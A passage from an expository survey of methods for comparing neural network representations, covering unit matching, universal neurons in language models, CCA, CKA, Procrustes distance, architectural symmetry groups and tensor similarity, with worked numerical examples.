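Correlation detects only straight-line relationships. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's value reveals about the other's, whatever the form of the relationship. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

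### Best partners and exclusive partners

There are two simple ways to turn the correlations into a matching. The first pairs each unit in one network with its most correlated unit in the other, even if several units share a partner. Li and colleagues call this a semi-matching. The second is a one-to-one matching, which gives every unit its own partner and maximizes the sum of the correlations between paired units. An invented example with three units in each network shows how they differ.

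| | Unit p | Unit q | Unit r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit a | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Unit b | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Unit c | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If a, b and c are each matched to their best partner, a and b both pair with p and c pairs with q, for an average correlation of 0.8. A one-to-one matching keeps a with p and c with q but has to pair b with r, at a correlation of only 0.2, so the average falls to 0.6. Matching p, q and r to their best partners also gives an average of 0.6.

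In the real networks, the two methods agreed for most units, especially the most highly correlated ones. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated with the unit than its best partner was. In the first layer, units' correlations with their best partners ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3, and they declined similarly in the other convolutional layers. Many units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5.

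| Convolutional layer | Units in the layer | Units with no partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 96 | 17% |
| Second | 256 | 37% |
| Third | 384 | 63% |
| Fourth | 384 | 92% |
| Fifth | 256 | 75% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core of features, while other features are rare and appear only in some networks. The shared core is well supported for the early layers. It is less certain that the rare features are missing from the other networks, because a unit without a good match may still respond to something that is spread over several units in the other network.

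### The sixth face unit

They illustrate this possibility with a hypothetical case in which one network uses six units to cover a subspace of human faces and the other uses five to cover the same subspace. A one-to-one matching can pair five of the six sensibly, but the sixth gets an almost unrelated partner. The sixth unit then looks like a feature that only one network has, although both networks represent the same range of faces.

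Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, avoid the leftover unit by allowing a unit to be split among several matches. Each of the six units has a weight of 1/6, and each of the five has room for a weight of 1/5. If each of the five is matched with one whole unit, it has room for another 1/30, which adds up to 1/6 across the five, enough for the sixth unit. The method chooses the fractions that make the matched units as similar as possible. The resulting distance between layers is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality.

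Best-partner scores have neither property, and Khosla and Williams use three networks to show how misleading they can be. X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, while Z has six units, copied from both. X and Y each match Z perfectly but have a similarity of zero to each other. Soft matching gives each of them a similarity of 50% to Z. It improves the comparison of layers, but it doesn't identify which units share a concept, since the sixth face unit now has up to five partial counterparts.

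### Predicting a unit from a few others

Li and colleagues tested directly whether several units of one network can do the work of one unit in another. They predicted each unit of the second network as a weighted sum of the first network's units. If $X$ and $Y$ are the two layers' activation matrices, the method looks for the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\lVert Y - XW\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{i,j}|W_{ij}|.$$

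The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes the size of the weights, which makes many of them exactly or nearly zero. With a larger $\lambda$, the prediction therefore uses fewer units.

In the first layer, a penalty that reduced the number of predictors for each unit from a possible 96 to an average of 4.7 raised the average error from 0.170 to 0.235. In the second layer, reducing the predictors from a possible 256 to an average of 2.5 raised the error from 0.372 to 0.392. Li and colleagues describe the code in these layers as a mixture of local and slightly distributed. Units with a good individual partner suggest a local code, and units that can be predicted from a few others suggest a slightly distributed one. In a fully distributed code, each prediction would need most of the units in the layer.

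The results for the deeper layers were inconclusive. In the fourth layer, the error was 0.478 without a penalty and 0.488 with the strongest one, so the prediction hardly used the other network. The representations may differ, or the fitting may have failed. A mild penalty lowered the error in all five layers, which suggests that the fits without a penalty had not finished training or had overfitted.

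To find the groups, they merged units step by step, starting with those that had the largest prediction weights between them. Most of the smallest clusters in the first layer contained one unit from each network. Some larger clusters contained four units from each network, and the two sets of four appeared to span the same four-dimensional subspace with different individual directions. Researchers have since found the same pattern in sparse autoencoders.

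Li and colleagues also used spectral clustering, which can group any number of units from one network with any number from the other. They treated the units of both networks as points in one graph and linked two units if their correlation exceeded a threshold. If $A$ is the matrix of link strengths and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of each unit's total link strength, the eigenvectors of $D - A$ with the smallest eigenvalues give strongly linked units similar coordinates. A standard clustering algorithm then uses these coordinates to divide the units into groups. In the second layer, one group had four units from the first network and three from the second, all of which responded to green objects.

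Since these groups don't overlap, belonging to the same group is an equivalence relation. But the researchers chose the number of groups, starting with 40 for the first layer and 100 for each of the others, and the clustering algorithm starts from random positions. Every unit must go into exactly one group, even if it responds to both green objects and round ones. The method would therefore produce classes even if the units had no natural grouping.

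### Exact and approximate matches between groups

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, defined precisely how to compare groups of units. They represent a unit $v$ by its activation vector $z_v$, the list of its values over the probe set, and a group of units by the span of its activation vectors, the set of all their weighted sums. They use the span because the next layer receives only weighted sums, so two groups with the same span can supply it with the same information.

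A group $X$ in one network and a group $Y$ in the other form an exact match if their spans are equal. They form an $\epsilon$-approximate match if every unit in either group lies close to the other group's span:

$$\operatorname{dist}(z_x, \operatorname{span}(z_Y)) \le \epsilon\lVert z_x\rVert \quad\text{and}\quad \operatorname{dist}(z_y, \operatorname{span}(z_X)) \le \epsilon\lVert z_y\rVert$$

for all $x$ in $X$ and $y$ in $Y$. Combining two matches always gives another match, so any two layers have a single largest one, the maximum match. A match that isn't a combination of smaller ones is called simple. Many simple matches with one unit on each side would mean that the networks agree unit by unit.

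Exact matching is an equivalence relation between groups of units, since it only requires that their spans be equal. If the activation vectors within each network are linearly independent, the overlap of two exact matches is also an exact match, so every unit in the maximum match belongs to a unique smallest match. Approximate matching is not transitive, and the overlap of two approximate matches need not be a match. A unit can then belong to several different smallest matches, and nothing determines which one is its real counterpart.

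Wang and colleagues applied the definition to two families of image classifiers, VGG and ResNet, training five networks with different seeds for each experiment. They measured the share of units in the two compared layers that belong to the maximum match. This share was very low for most convolutional layers and almost zero in the deeper networks. It was higher near the input and the output, but even there they found few simple matches containing just a handful of units. They concluded that "almost no single neuron (or a small set of neurons)" learns a similar representation in both networks.

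This sounds much more pessimistic than Li and colleagues' results, partly because the standard is stricter. If we subtract each unit's mean activation, two units with correlation $r$ each lie at a relative distance of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ from the other's span. A correlation of 0.5 therefore counts as a match only if $\epsilon$ is at least 0.87.

A single unusual unit can also make the maximum match empty. Suppose that over three inputs, the first network's units have activation vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the second network's have (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and $\epsilon$ is 0.6. The algorithm that finds the maximum match deletes (1, 0, 1) because its relative distance from the first network's span is 0.71. Without that unit, the relative distance of each of the first network's units from the second network's span rises from 0.58 to 0.71, so the algorithm deletes them too. The maximum match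 is then empty because (1, 1, 0) has nothing left to match, although it is exactly the sum of the first network's two units.

Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks had learned different representations or subspace matching was the wrong measure. Other experiments point to an answer between the extremes. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found that even very wide image networks do not learn the same axes when they start from different weights. The correlation between their axes rose significantly when the networks had identical, frozen early layers, so some of the disagreement in later layers seems to originate in the early ones.

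The axes of activation space aren't arbitrary. Khosla and Williams took pairs of image classifiers trained from different seeds and gradually rotated one network's activation space, which turns each unit into a mixture of units. The soft-matching similarity fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. This is probably because these networks set negative values to zero separately for each unit. Reordering the units doesn't interfere with that step, but most rotations do.

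### Universal neurons in language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about networks that predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. They used 100 million tokens to compare five GPT2-medium models trained from different seeds. Unlike Li and colleagues, they compared each unit with the units in every layer of the other models.

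With almost a hundred thousand candidates, a unit may find a fairly good partner by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore computed a baseline by replacing the units of each layer with random mixtures of them. If $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation of unit $i$ with unit $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is its correlation with the $j$th random mixture, the excess correlation is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\right),$$

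where the sum runs over the four other models. They called a unit universal if this exceeded 0.5, a threshold for which they claimed no principled basis. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 units in the reference model qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in GPT2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model.

Most of the universal units were inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few. Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of them into families.

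| Family | What the units respond to |
|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it (found for 18 of the 26 letters) |
| Previous token | The token before the current one, such as a comma |
| Position | The token's place in the text |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms and similar properties |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medical writing or places in Canada |

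Other units are easier to describe by their effect on the output. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, and suppression neurons lower it. An entropy neuron makes the model more or less certain while hardly changing the ranking of possible next tokens. A unit like this can recur in several networks without representing any property of the text, so finding the same unit in two networks doesn't always mean that they share a concept.

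### Repeating the search in later models

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the test on five GPT2-small models at three points in training. The share of universal units rose from 4.74% at 100,000 training steps to 5.71% at 300,000, and more than 80% of the units that were universal at one point remained so at the next. Their criterion was somewhat looser because they looked at each of the other models separately instead of averaging over all four. At 300,000 steps, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 cut the share of units that passed from 11.33% to 2.41%.

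They also set the outputs of the universal units to zero, which changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing all the other units, which make up about 94% of the total. Universal units in the first layer had a disproportionate effect, however. The result shows that these units matter in their own model, but not that their partners do the same job in other models.

Gurnee and colleagues wondered whether larger models have fewer universal units. Size can't fully explain their results, since Pythia-160M is not much larger than GPT2-small, but its share of universal units was less than a third as large. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied the question in language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They compared models from different families, which is a harder test than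 changing the seed. They paired two units only if each was the other's most correlated partner, and called the paired units Rosetta Neurons.

The number of pairs grew roughly as $N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of units and $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many units therefore has three to five times as many shared units, but they make up a smaller fraction of the total. Untrained networks had very few pairs and showed no such growth.

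Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern as competition among features for a limited number of units. They assume that the $r$th most important feature has an importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than 1. The most important features get units largely to themselves, and the rest share units in combinations that differ from network to network. The number of features with their own unit then grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. Because $\beta$ is assumed to be greater than 1, the fraction of units that match across networks must shrink as $N$ grows, so the observed exponents only weakly support the explanation. They also predicted that the matching units become more selective in larger models while the others do not, which is a better test. They confirmed this in language and vision models using approximate measures of selectivity.

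de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, examined a different part of language models, the residual stream. This is the running vector to which each layer adds its results, and no operation there sets negative values to zero coordinate by coordinate. They compared one reference model with others, and the average correlation between matched coordinates was 0.27, against 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but it appeared in all twelve pairs. Two versions of Pythia-160M that differed in their seed reached 0.30. The best rotation they could find did much better in every case, so most of what the models share does not lie along individual coordinates. They add that the axes of image networks come much closer to the best possible alignment.

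### Can one unit be the shared concept?

Identifying a concept with a single unit works well in practice for a minority of units, and the best candidates are selective units, which respond to one kind of thing. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) scored how selective each unit is and compared that score with the unit's highest correlation with any unit in another model. More selective units had higher correlations in all twelve ordered pairs of four image networks, and the same pattern held more weakly in three language models.

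Dravid and colleagues used a single shared unit from the language model Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from code in several programming languages. It scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a unit that also responded to JavaScript but had no counterpart scored 0.09. They did not run the same test with the shared unit's counterpart in the other model, so the experiment shows that the unit is selective but not that both models distinguish JavaScript from other code in the same way.

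A reliable unit may not be the only one for its concept. Gurnee and colleagues found many near duplicates within a single model, including 105 units that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. Networks with such duplicates can still share a concept, because an equivalence class can contain several units from one network, but the concept can't be identified with any one of those units. The duplicates may also agree only on common inputs and respond to different rare ones.

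The matching rules do not by themselves guarantee equivalence classes, because neither correlating above a threshold nor being mutual best matches is a transitive relation. To find units shared by three families of models, Dravid and colleagues took the units of one model that had a partner in each of the other two, but this does not require those two partners to be each other's best match. Checking whether they are would show how often the matches are transitive in practice.

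A network may still have a concept when no single unit matches. In Li and colleagues' networks, four units in one and three in the other responded to green objects. Matching these units one to one would give three shared features and one that belongs to the first network alone, even though all seven respond to the same kind of object.

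## Comparing whole layers up to rotation or rescaling

A group of units can have a counterpart in another network even when the individual units do not, and the largest such group is a whole layer. To compare two layers, researchers first decide which differences to ignore, such as the order of the units or a rotation of the activation space. With a suitable choice, being the same apart from those differences is an exact equivalence relation that needs no threshold. But the same two layers can be equivalent under one choice and not under another, and researchers disagree about which choice is right.

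### From a group to a set of classes

Let $X$ and $Y$ be two layers' activation matrices over the same probe set, and let $G$ be the set of matrices we may apply to activation patterns. The layers are equivalent if $X = YT$ for some $T$ in $G$.

If $G$ is a group, the relation has all three properties. $G$ contains the identity matrix $I$, and $X = XI$, so every layer is equivalent to itself. If $X = YT$, then $Y = XT^{-1}$, and $G$ contains $T^{-1}$, so the relation is symmetric. If $X = YT$ and $Y = ZS$, then $X = ZST$, and $G$ contains $ST$, so the relation is transitive. If $G$ is not a group, the relation can fail to be transitive. For example, the set of all rotations by at most 10 degrees contains the identity and the inverse of each member, but two of its rotations in succession can make a turn of 20 degrees, which is outside the set.

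The set of these equivalence classes is called the quotient set. A larger group gives fewer, larger classes. Klabunde and colleagues arrange the usual groups in a hierarchy. Every reordering of the units is also a rotation or reflection, and every rotation or reflection is also an invertible linear map (multiplication by a matrix that another matrix can undo). *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) likewise ranks similarity scores by how flexible a mapping they allow.

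### A quarter turn and a stretch

Three small layers, each with two units and three inputs, show how much depends on the group.

| Input | $X$ | $Y$ | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Second | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 3) |
| Third | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −3) |

$Y$ is $X$ rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, and $Z$ is $X$ with the second unit's values tripled. Each column sums to zero. Researchers usually arrange this by subtracting each unit's average, so that adding a constant to a unit's values doesn't affect the comparison.

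The strictest comparison ignores only the order of the units. The distance is then

$$d_P(X,Y) = \min_P \lVert X - YP\rVert,$$

where $P$ runs over all reorderings and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Two units have only two possible orders. As they stand, $X$ and $Y$ are 4 apart. Swapping the columns of $Y$ makes the first row agree but leaves a difference of 2 in each of the others, so the distance is $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83. The swap doesn't bring it to zero because $Y$'s first unit is $X$'s second unit with the sign reversed.

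The Procrustes distance also ignores rotations and reflections. It replaces $P$ with any matrix $Q$ for which $Q^\top Q = I$, and it has an exact formula:

$$d_O(X,Y)^2 = \min_Q \lVert X - YQ\rVert^2 = \lVert X\rVert^2 + \lVert Y\rVert^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*.$$

The last term is the sum of the singular values of $X^\top Y$, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its main directions. The distance between $X$ and $Y$ is now 0 because rotating $Y$ back gives $X$. For $X$ and $Z$, the squared sizes are 8 and 24, and both singular values are 6. The squared distance is therefore $8 + 24 - 24 = 8$, and the distance is again 2.83.

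To ignore invertible linear maps as well, we first whiten each layer, replacing $X$ with $X(X^\top X)^{-1/2}$, which makes the units uncorrelated and equally large. Whitening divides the two columns of $X$ by $\sqrt 6$ and $\sqrt 2$, and those of $Z$ by $\sqrt 6$ and $3\sqrt 2$. This cancels the tripling, so the whitened layers are identical and their distance is 0. We don't minimise over all invertible linear maps directly because they change distances, so the result would depend on which layer we fitted to the other, as it does when researchers predict one layer from the other by linear regression.

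Rotating whitened layers onto each other is equivalent to canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds the weighted sum of one layer's units and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate most highly. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The correlations $\rho_1, \rho_2, \ldots$ are the singular values of the product of the whitened layers, and their average is a common similarity score. For $X$ and $Z$, both correlations are 1.

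### Too few inputs

Now take a fourth layer with rows (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1) and (−2, 0). It nearly merges the first two inputs and puts the third far away, whereas in $X$ the second and third inputs are the closest pair. Yet

$$X\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.05\\ 1.5 & -0.05\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.1\\ 1 & -0.1\\ -2 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the matrix is invertible, so CCA gives these two layers a perfect score.

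Any other two-unit layer would get the same score, as long as its three points don't lie on a line. A centred unit's three values add up to zero, so two of them determine the third, and all possible columns lie in a two-dimensional space. Two columns that aren't multiples of each other span that space, so every other unit is a weighted sum of them. Whitening turns every triangle into the same equilateral triangle. The relation is still an equivalence relation, but it puts all non-degenerate layers in one class.

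This problem also arises in real networks. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that any score that ignores invertible linear maps is the same for all full-rank layers with at least as many units as there are inputs. Some convolutional layers have more units than their training set has images. Even slightly more inputs than units are too few for a reliable comparison. Williams and colleagues found that the more differences a distance ignores, the more inputs it needs before it becomes stable.

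Kornblith and colleagues also argued that a score shouldn't ignore linear maps, because it matters how much activations vary along each direction. Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Networks trained from different seeds also have similar large principal components, the directions along which a layer's patterns vary most. A score that ignores linear maps can't show whether two networks match in these directions or only in those with little variation.

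They proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the dot products between inputs. Each layer gives a table of them, $XX^\top$ or $YY^\top$, and linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables treated as long vectors:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert}.$$

This resembles representational similarity analysis, but uses dot products instead of distances. CKA is unaffected by rotations, reflections and scaling all units by the same factor. It is 1 for $X$ and $Y$, $72/(\sqrt{40}\sqrt{360}) = 0.6$ for $X$ and $Z$, and 0.48 for $X$ and the fourth layer. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different starting weights, where the earlier scores failed. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the usual estimate can be too high when there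 are few inputs, which is one reason to compare it with the score that unrelated layers would get by chance.

### Distances between classes

Williams and colleagues showed that if the transformations form a group and preserve distance, the smallest distance after alignment is always a proper metric on the equivalence classes. It is symmetric, is zero only within a class and obeys the triangle inequality. The last property holds because if we align $Z$ with $Y$ and $Y$ with $X$, the two alignments in succession also align $Z$ with $X$. The best direct alignment is at least as good, so the direct distance can't exceed the sum of the other two.

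Common scores based on CCA, CKA and representational similarity analysis are symmetric but don't obey the triangle inequality, often because researchers turn a cosine into a distance by subtracting it from 1. For three vectors at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, this gives 0.23 for each neighbouring pair and 0.83 for the outer pair, which is more than $0.23 + 0.23 = 0.46$. Using the angle as the distance fixes this, since $40 + 40 = 80$. Williams and colleagues therefore apply the arccosine to the average canonical correlation or to CKA. The CKA of 0.6 between $X$ and $Z$ becomes an angle of about 53 degrees.

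They tested how often the violations occur in practice. They took 2,000 networks from NAS-Bench-101, a collection of 423,624 designs for image classifiers. Using one minus a regularised average canonical correlation as the score, they found violations for 10,128 of 100,000 random pairs in the networks' first layer. In recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain, only 17 of 1,128 pairs had violations under the same score, and 14 did under representational similarity analysis. Even so, grouping the brain regions with the uncorrected score produced a noticeably different tree from the one the true metric gave.

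Using the repaired distances, Williams and colleagues placed each network as a point in an ordinary space of about 20 dimensions. This distorted 95% of the distances between networks by at most about 10%. Networks that were close in one layer tended to be close in the others. A network's position also helped predict its accuracy on test images, even when the position came from the first layer. This is surprising because the first layer has the same design in every network. The differences there must come from the training signals that the later layers send back.

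"Within a small distance" is not transitive for layers, even under a proper metric, just as it isn't for single directions. Let $X_2$ be $X$ with its second unit doubled. Up to rotation, $X$ is 1.41 from $X_2$, and $X_2$ is 1.41 from $Z$, but $X$ is 2.83 from $Z$. With a tolerance of 1.5, $X$ matches $X_2$ and $X_2$ matches $Z$, but $X$ does not match $Z$. The exact relation avoids this by putting $X$, $X_2$ and $Z$ in three different classes. But it would also separate two layers that differ by a rounding error, so for separately trained networks nearly every class would have one member.

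### Letting the architecture decide

Researchers have often chosen the group by asking which differences seem unimportant. Klabunde and colleagues point out that the answer depends on the case. Some word representations have axes with fixed meanings, such as a scale from dark to bright, and rotating the axes would destroy those meanings.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, derived the group from the network's architecture instead. Let $\sigma$ be the rule that each unit applies to its sum. They look for every invertible matrix $A$ that has a counterpart $B$ such that

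$$\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z)$$

for every list of sums $z$. If we change the weights into the layer by such an $A$, we can undo the effect by changing the weights out of it. The resulting network has the same design and the same outputs, but different activation patterns. These matrices form a group, which Godfrey and colleagues call the intertwiner group.

The group depends on $\sigma$. For ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero, it contains all reorderings of the units combined with multiplying each unit by its own positive number. Rescaling works because tripling a sum before setting negatives to zero gives the same result as tripling it after. A rotation fails because the order matters. For example, ReLU turns the sums (1, −1) and (1, −2) both into (1, 0), but rotating them by 90 degrees first gives (1, 1) and (2, 1), which ReLU doesn't change. $B$ would therefore have to send (1, 0) to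 two different points. For the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped rule, the group contains only reorderings. If units simply pass on their sums, it contains every invertible matrix.

The ReLU group gives a fourth pattern of verdicts on the example.

| Differences ignored | $X$ and $Y$ | $X$ and $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the units | Different | Different |
| Order and positive scale of each unit | Different | Same |
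| Rotation and reflection | Same | Different |
| Any invertible linear map | Same | Same |

No two groups give the same result for both pairs, so "the same representation" is ambiguous until we specify the group. The choice of group also determines which claims about a concept make sense for a whole class. "One unit responds to dogs" can stay true after reordering and rescaling, but usually not after a rotation. "Dogs are closer to cats than to ships" stays true after a rotation but can become false after a general linear map. "A weighted sum of the units separates dogs from everything else" stays true after any invertible linear map.

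An exact match between layers also pairs up their directions. If $X = YQ$, then for any direction $v$ in $X$'s space, $Xv = Y(Qv)$, so $Qv$ has the same value in $Y$ as $v$ has in $X$ on every input. A researcher who finds a direction for dogs in one layer can therefore find the matching direction in the other. But the match also pairs meaningless directions, so it doesn't show which ones are concepts. When the match is only approximate, the best-fitting rotations between three networks can be inconsistent with each other, as one-to-one matchings of units can.

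Godfrey and colleagues tested whether their symmetry group describes the differences between trained networks. They took pairs of small image classifiers, trained from different seeds to about 91% accuracy, and connected the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through an adjustable layer. When this layer could apply any linear map and add a constant, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder and rescale channels, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers they tried. The architecture's symmetries therefore explain much, but not all, of the difference between seeds.

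In a second test, Godfrey and colleagues applied either a random reordering and rescaling or a random rotation just before a ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. The network recovered much better from reordering and rescaling than from rotation. They also rotated the activation space of ResNet-50, an image network, and counted how many of the new axes matched a recognisable concept. The count fell as the rotation increased. It did not fall in a version without ReLU at that point, although that version had far fewer recognisable axes to begin with. These results support the view that individual units are special only where the architecture makes them so.

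The derivation doesn't account for training. For example, weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours some rescalings over others. More importantly, the symmetries show that certain changes to a layer are harmless, but two networks may differ in other ways and still use the same information. Linear maps have some theoretical support of their own, because for certain models identical outputs guarantee that the internal representations are linearly related.

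### A layer and the weights that read it

The next layer can also undo a change that the current layer could not have produced. If it multiplies the activation patterns $H$ by weights $W$, we can rotate the patterns by $Q$ and reverse the rotation in the weights without changing the result, since $(HQ)(Q^\top W) = HW$. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, concludes that a layer has no meaningful coordinates and that two versions of it should count as the same if they differ only by rotation, reflection and uniform scaling.

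This argument supports a larger group than Han uses, because $(HA)(A^{-1}W) = HW$ for any invertible $A$. Han leaves out uneven scaling because CKA and similar measures aren't invariant to it, so the choice of measures partly determines the group. Han notes that even rotations are only approximately harmless in real language models. Many of these models multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor before the next layer receives it, and a rotation interferes with that step.

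The more useful part of Han's analysis is the distinction between two quotients. We can sort layers alone into classes, or sort pairs of a layer and the weights that read it. Suppose the next layer reads the first unit. It receives 2, −1 and −1 from $X$ but 0, −1 and 1 from $Y$, unless we rotate its weights too. $X$ and $Y$ belong to the same class when we sort layers alone, but they lead to different outputs when read with the same weights.

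Han demonstrated the difference with damaged copies of the language models Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. In one repair, Han trained the internal patterns to match the original's until CKA reached about 0.99 in each layer. The repaired model's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was still between 100 and 10,000 times the original's, and the two models' most likely next tokens almost never matched. In another repair, Han trained only the outputs to match. Perplexity came within about 1% of the original's and the most likely next tokens matched 98% of the time, although the layers were no better aligned than after the failed repair. So when two networks are claimed to share a concept, finding the same arrangement of patterns in both doesn't show that both can use it.

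### Comparing functions instead of patterns

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) count two models as equivalent if one's outputs are always a fixed positive multiple of the other's. They calculate a similarity score, called tensor similarity, from the weights alone, so they don't need a probe set.

Tensor similarity works for multilinear models, whose layers multiply weighted sums together instead of setting negative values to zero. Such a model computes a polynomial, and different weights can give the same polynomial. For instance, $x_1x_2$ is also $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$, so a model with one hidden unit and a model with two can compute the same function. To compare two models, tensor similarity rewrites each model's weights in a standard form that depends only on the polynomial, then takes the cosine between the two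 forms. The cosine equals 1 exactly when the functions are equivalent.

The advantage appears when models differ only on unusual inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network to read house numbers, then added training pictures with a small black diamond in one corner, all labelled as the digit 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of pictures with the diamond, while its accuracy on normal pictures stayed high. To test whether a score detected this change, they calculated the average similarity between versions of the network from the same period, before or after the change, and subtracted the average similarity between versions from different periods. A larger difference means the score detected the change more clearly.

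| Score | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal pictures | 0.09 |
| Cosine between the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on pictures with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on pictures with the diamond worked best, but a researcher has to know about the diamond to do that. The same difficulty arose with the coloured pixels that Dujmović and colleagues planted.

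Tensor similarity gives a well-defined equivalence relation, but its use is limited. It applies only to multilinear networks, and most current networks aren't multilinear. The experiments compare versions of one network from different points in training, which is easier than comparing networks trained from different seeds. The relation also compares whole functions, so two models that compute the same polynomial through different intermediate steps are equivalent even if none of those steps correspond.

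### What each score misses

The scores also differ in how much weight they give to strong and faint directions. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated directions, one with a variance of 100 and the rest with a variance of 1, and we delete all but the strongest. CKA between the original and what remains is 0.995, so the change looks negligible. It looks substantial by the cosine that corresponds to the Procrustes distance, which is 0.71, and nearly total by the average canonical correlation over the original's directions, which is 0.01.

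The gap follows from the formulas. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as very similar to CCA, with added weights for each direction's variance. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that CKA adds up the squares of the singular values of $X^\top Y$, whereas the Procrustes formula adds up the values themselves, so CKA gives more weight to strong directions. The paper also proves that a CKA close enough to 1 guarantees a close Procrustes match. The CKA of 0.995 in the example with 100 directions is evidently not close enough.

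Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured these weaknesses in BERT, a 12-layer language model. They first compared copies trained from different seeds. Under a weighted version of CCA, the seventh layers of two copies were farther apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than the seventh layer was to the fourth or tenth layer of its own network. Under the Procrustes distance, they were closer only than layers of the same network at least four or five apart.

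They then deleted principal components from the last layer, starting with the smallest, until its distance from the intact layer exceeded the usual distance between seeds. At that point, they tested how well a simple classifier could still tell positive from negative sentences from what remained of the layer. The classifier's accuracy on the intact layer was 80%, and guessing would give 50%.

| Score | Components deleted before the score noticed | Accuracy at that point |
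|---|---|---|
| Weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CCA therefore exaggerates differences between seeds, and CKA misses losses that matter. This weakness in CKA may have contributed to Han's result. Han attributes the failed repair to CKA ignoring rotations, and argues that any measure that ignores them would fail in the same way. But a CKA of 0.99 is also possible when faint directions are missing, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

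Ding and colleagues then tested whether larger distances go with larger differences in what networks can do. The Procrustes distance did consistently well when the networks differed in depth or in the number of deleted components. But in some tests of performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, no score did better than chance. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) also cites earlier work by Davari and colleagues, who could change CKA to almost any value while hardly changing what the network computes.

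Khaous and Wisniewski argue that the choice of inputs matters more than the choice of score. They used vowels because phoneticians know independently how vowels are arranged. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract place each vowel on a plane, so the researchers could check a model's distances between vowels against a known answer. They compared 27 representations of speech in 15 languages and measured how much trained speech models improved on simple sound measurements in reproducing this arrangement. The trained models did better by a broadly similar margin under CKA, Procrustes and representational similarity analysis.

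On representational similarity analysis, the trained models' advantage was 0.0545. Swapping some vowels for others without changing their number changed this advantage by 0.146 on average, while increasing the number of vowels from 5 to 28 changed it by only 0.005. Comparisons between models were reliable despite such choices, but comparisons between languages were not. No choice of group can correct for this, because the relation $X = YT$ covers only the inputs included as rows.

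## Networks that give nearly the same outputs

In one of Han's repaired language models, the layers closely matched the original's but the outputs were very different. The reverse question is whether two networks with the same outputs must have similar layers. If so, researchers could tell whether two networks share a representation by comparing their behaviour, without choosing a similarity score. For a common kind of network, identical outputs determine the last hidden layer up to an invertible linear map, but nearly identical outputs do not, at least under the usual measure of nearness.

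### When the outputs are identical

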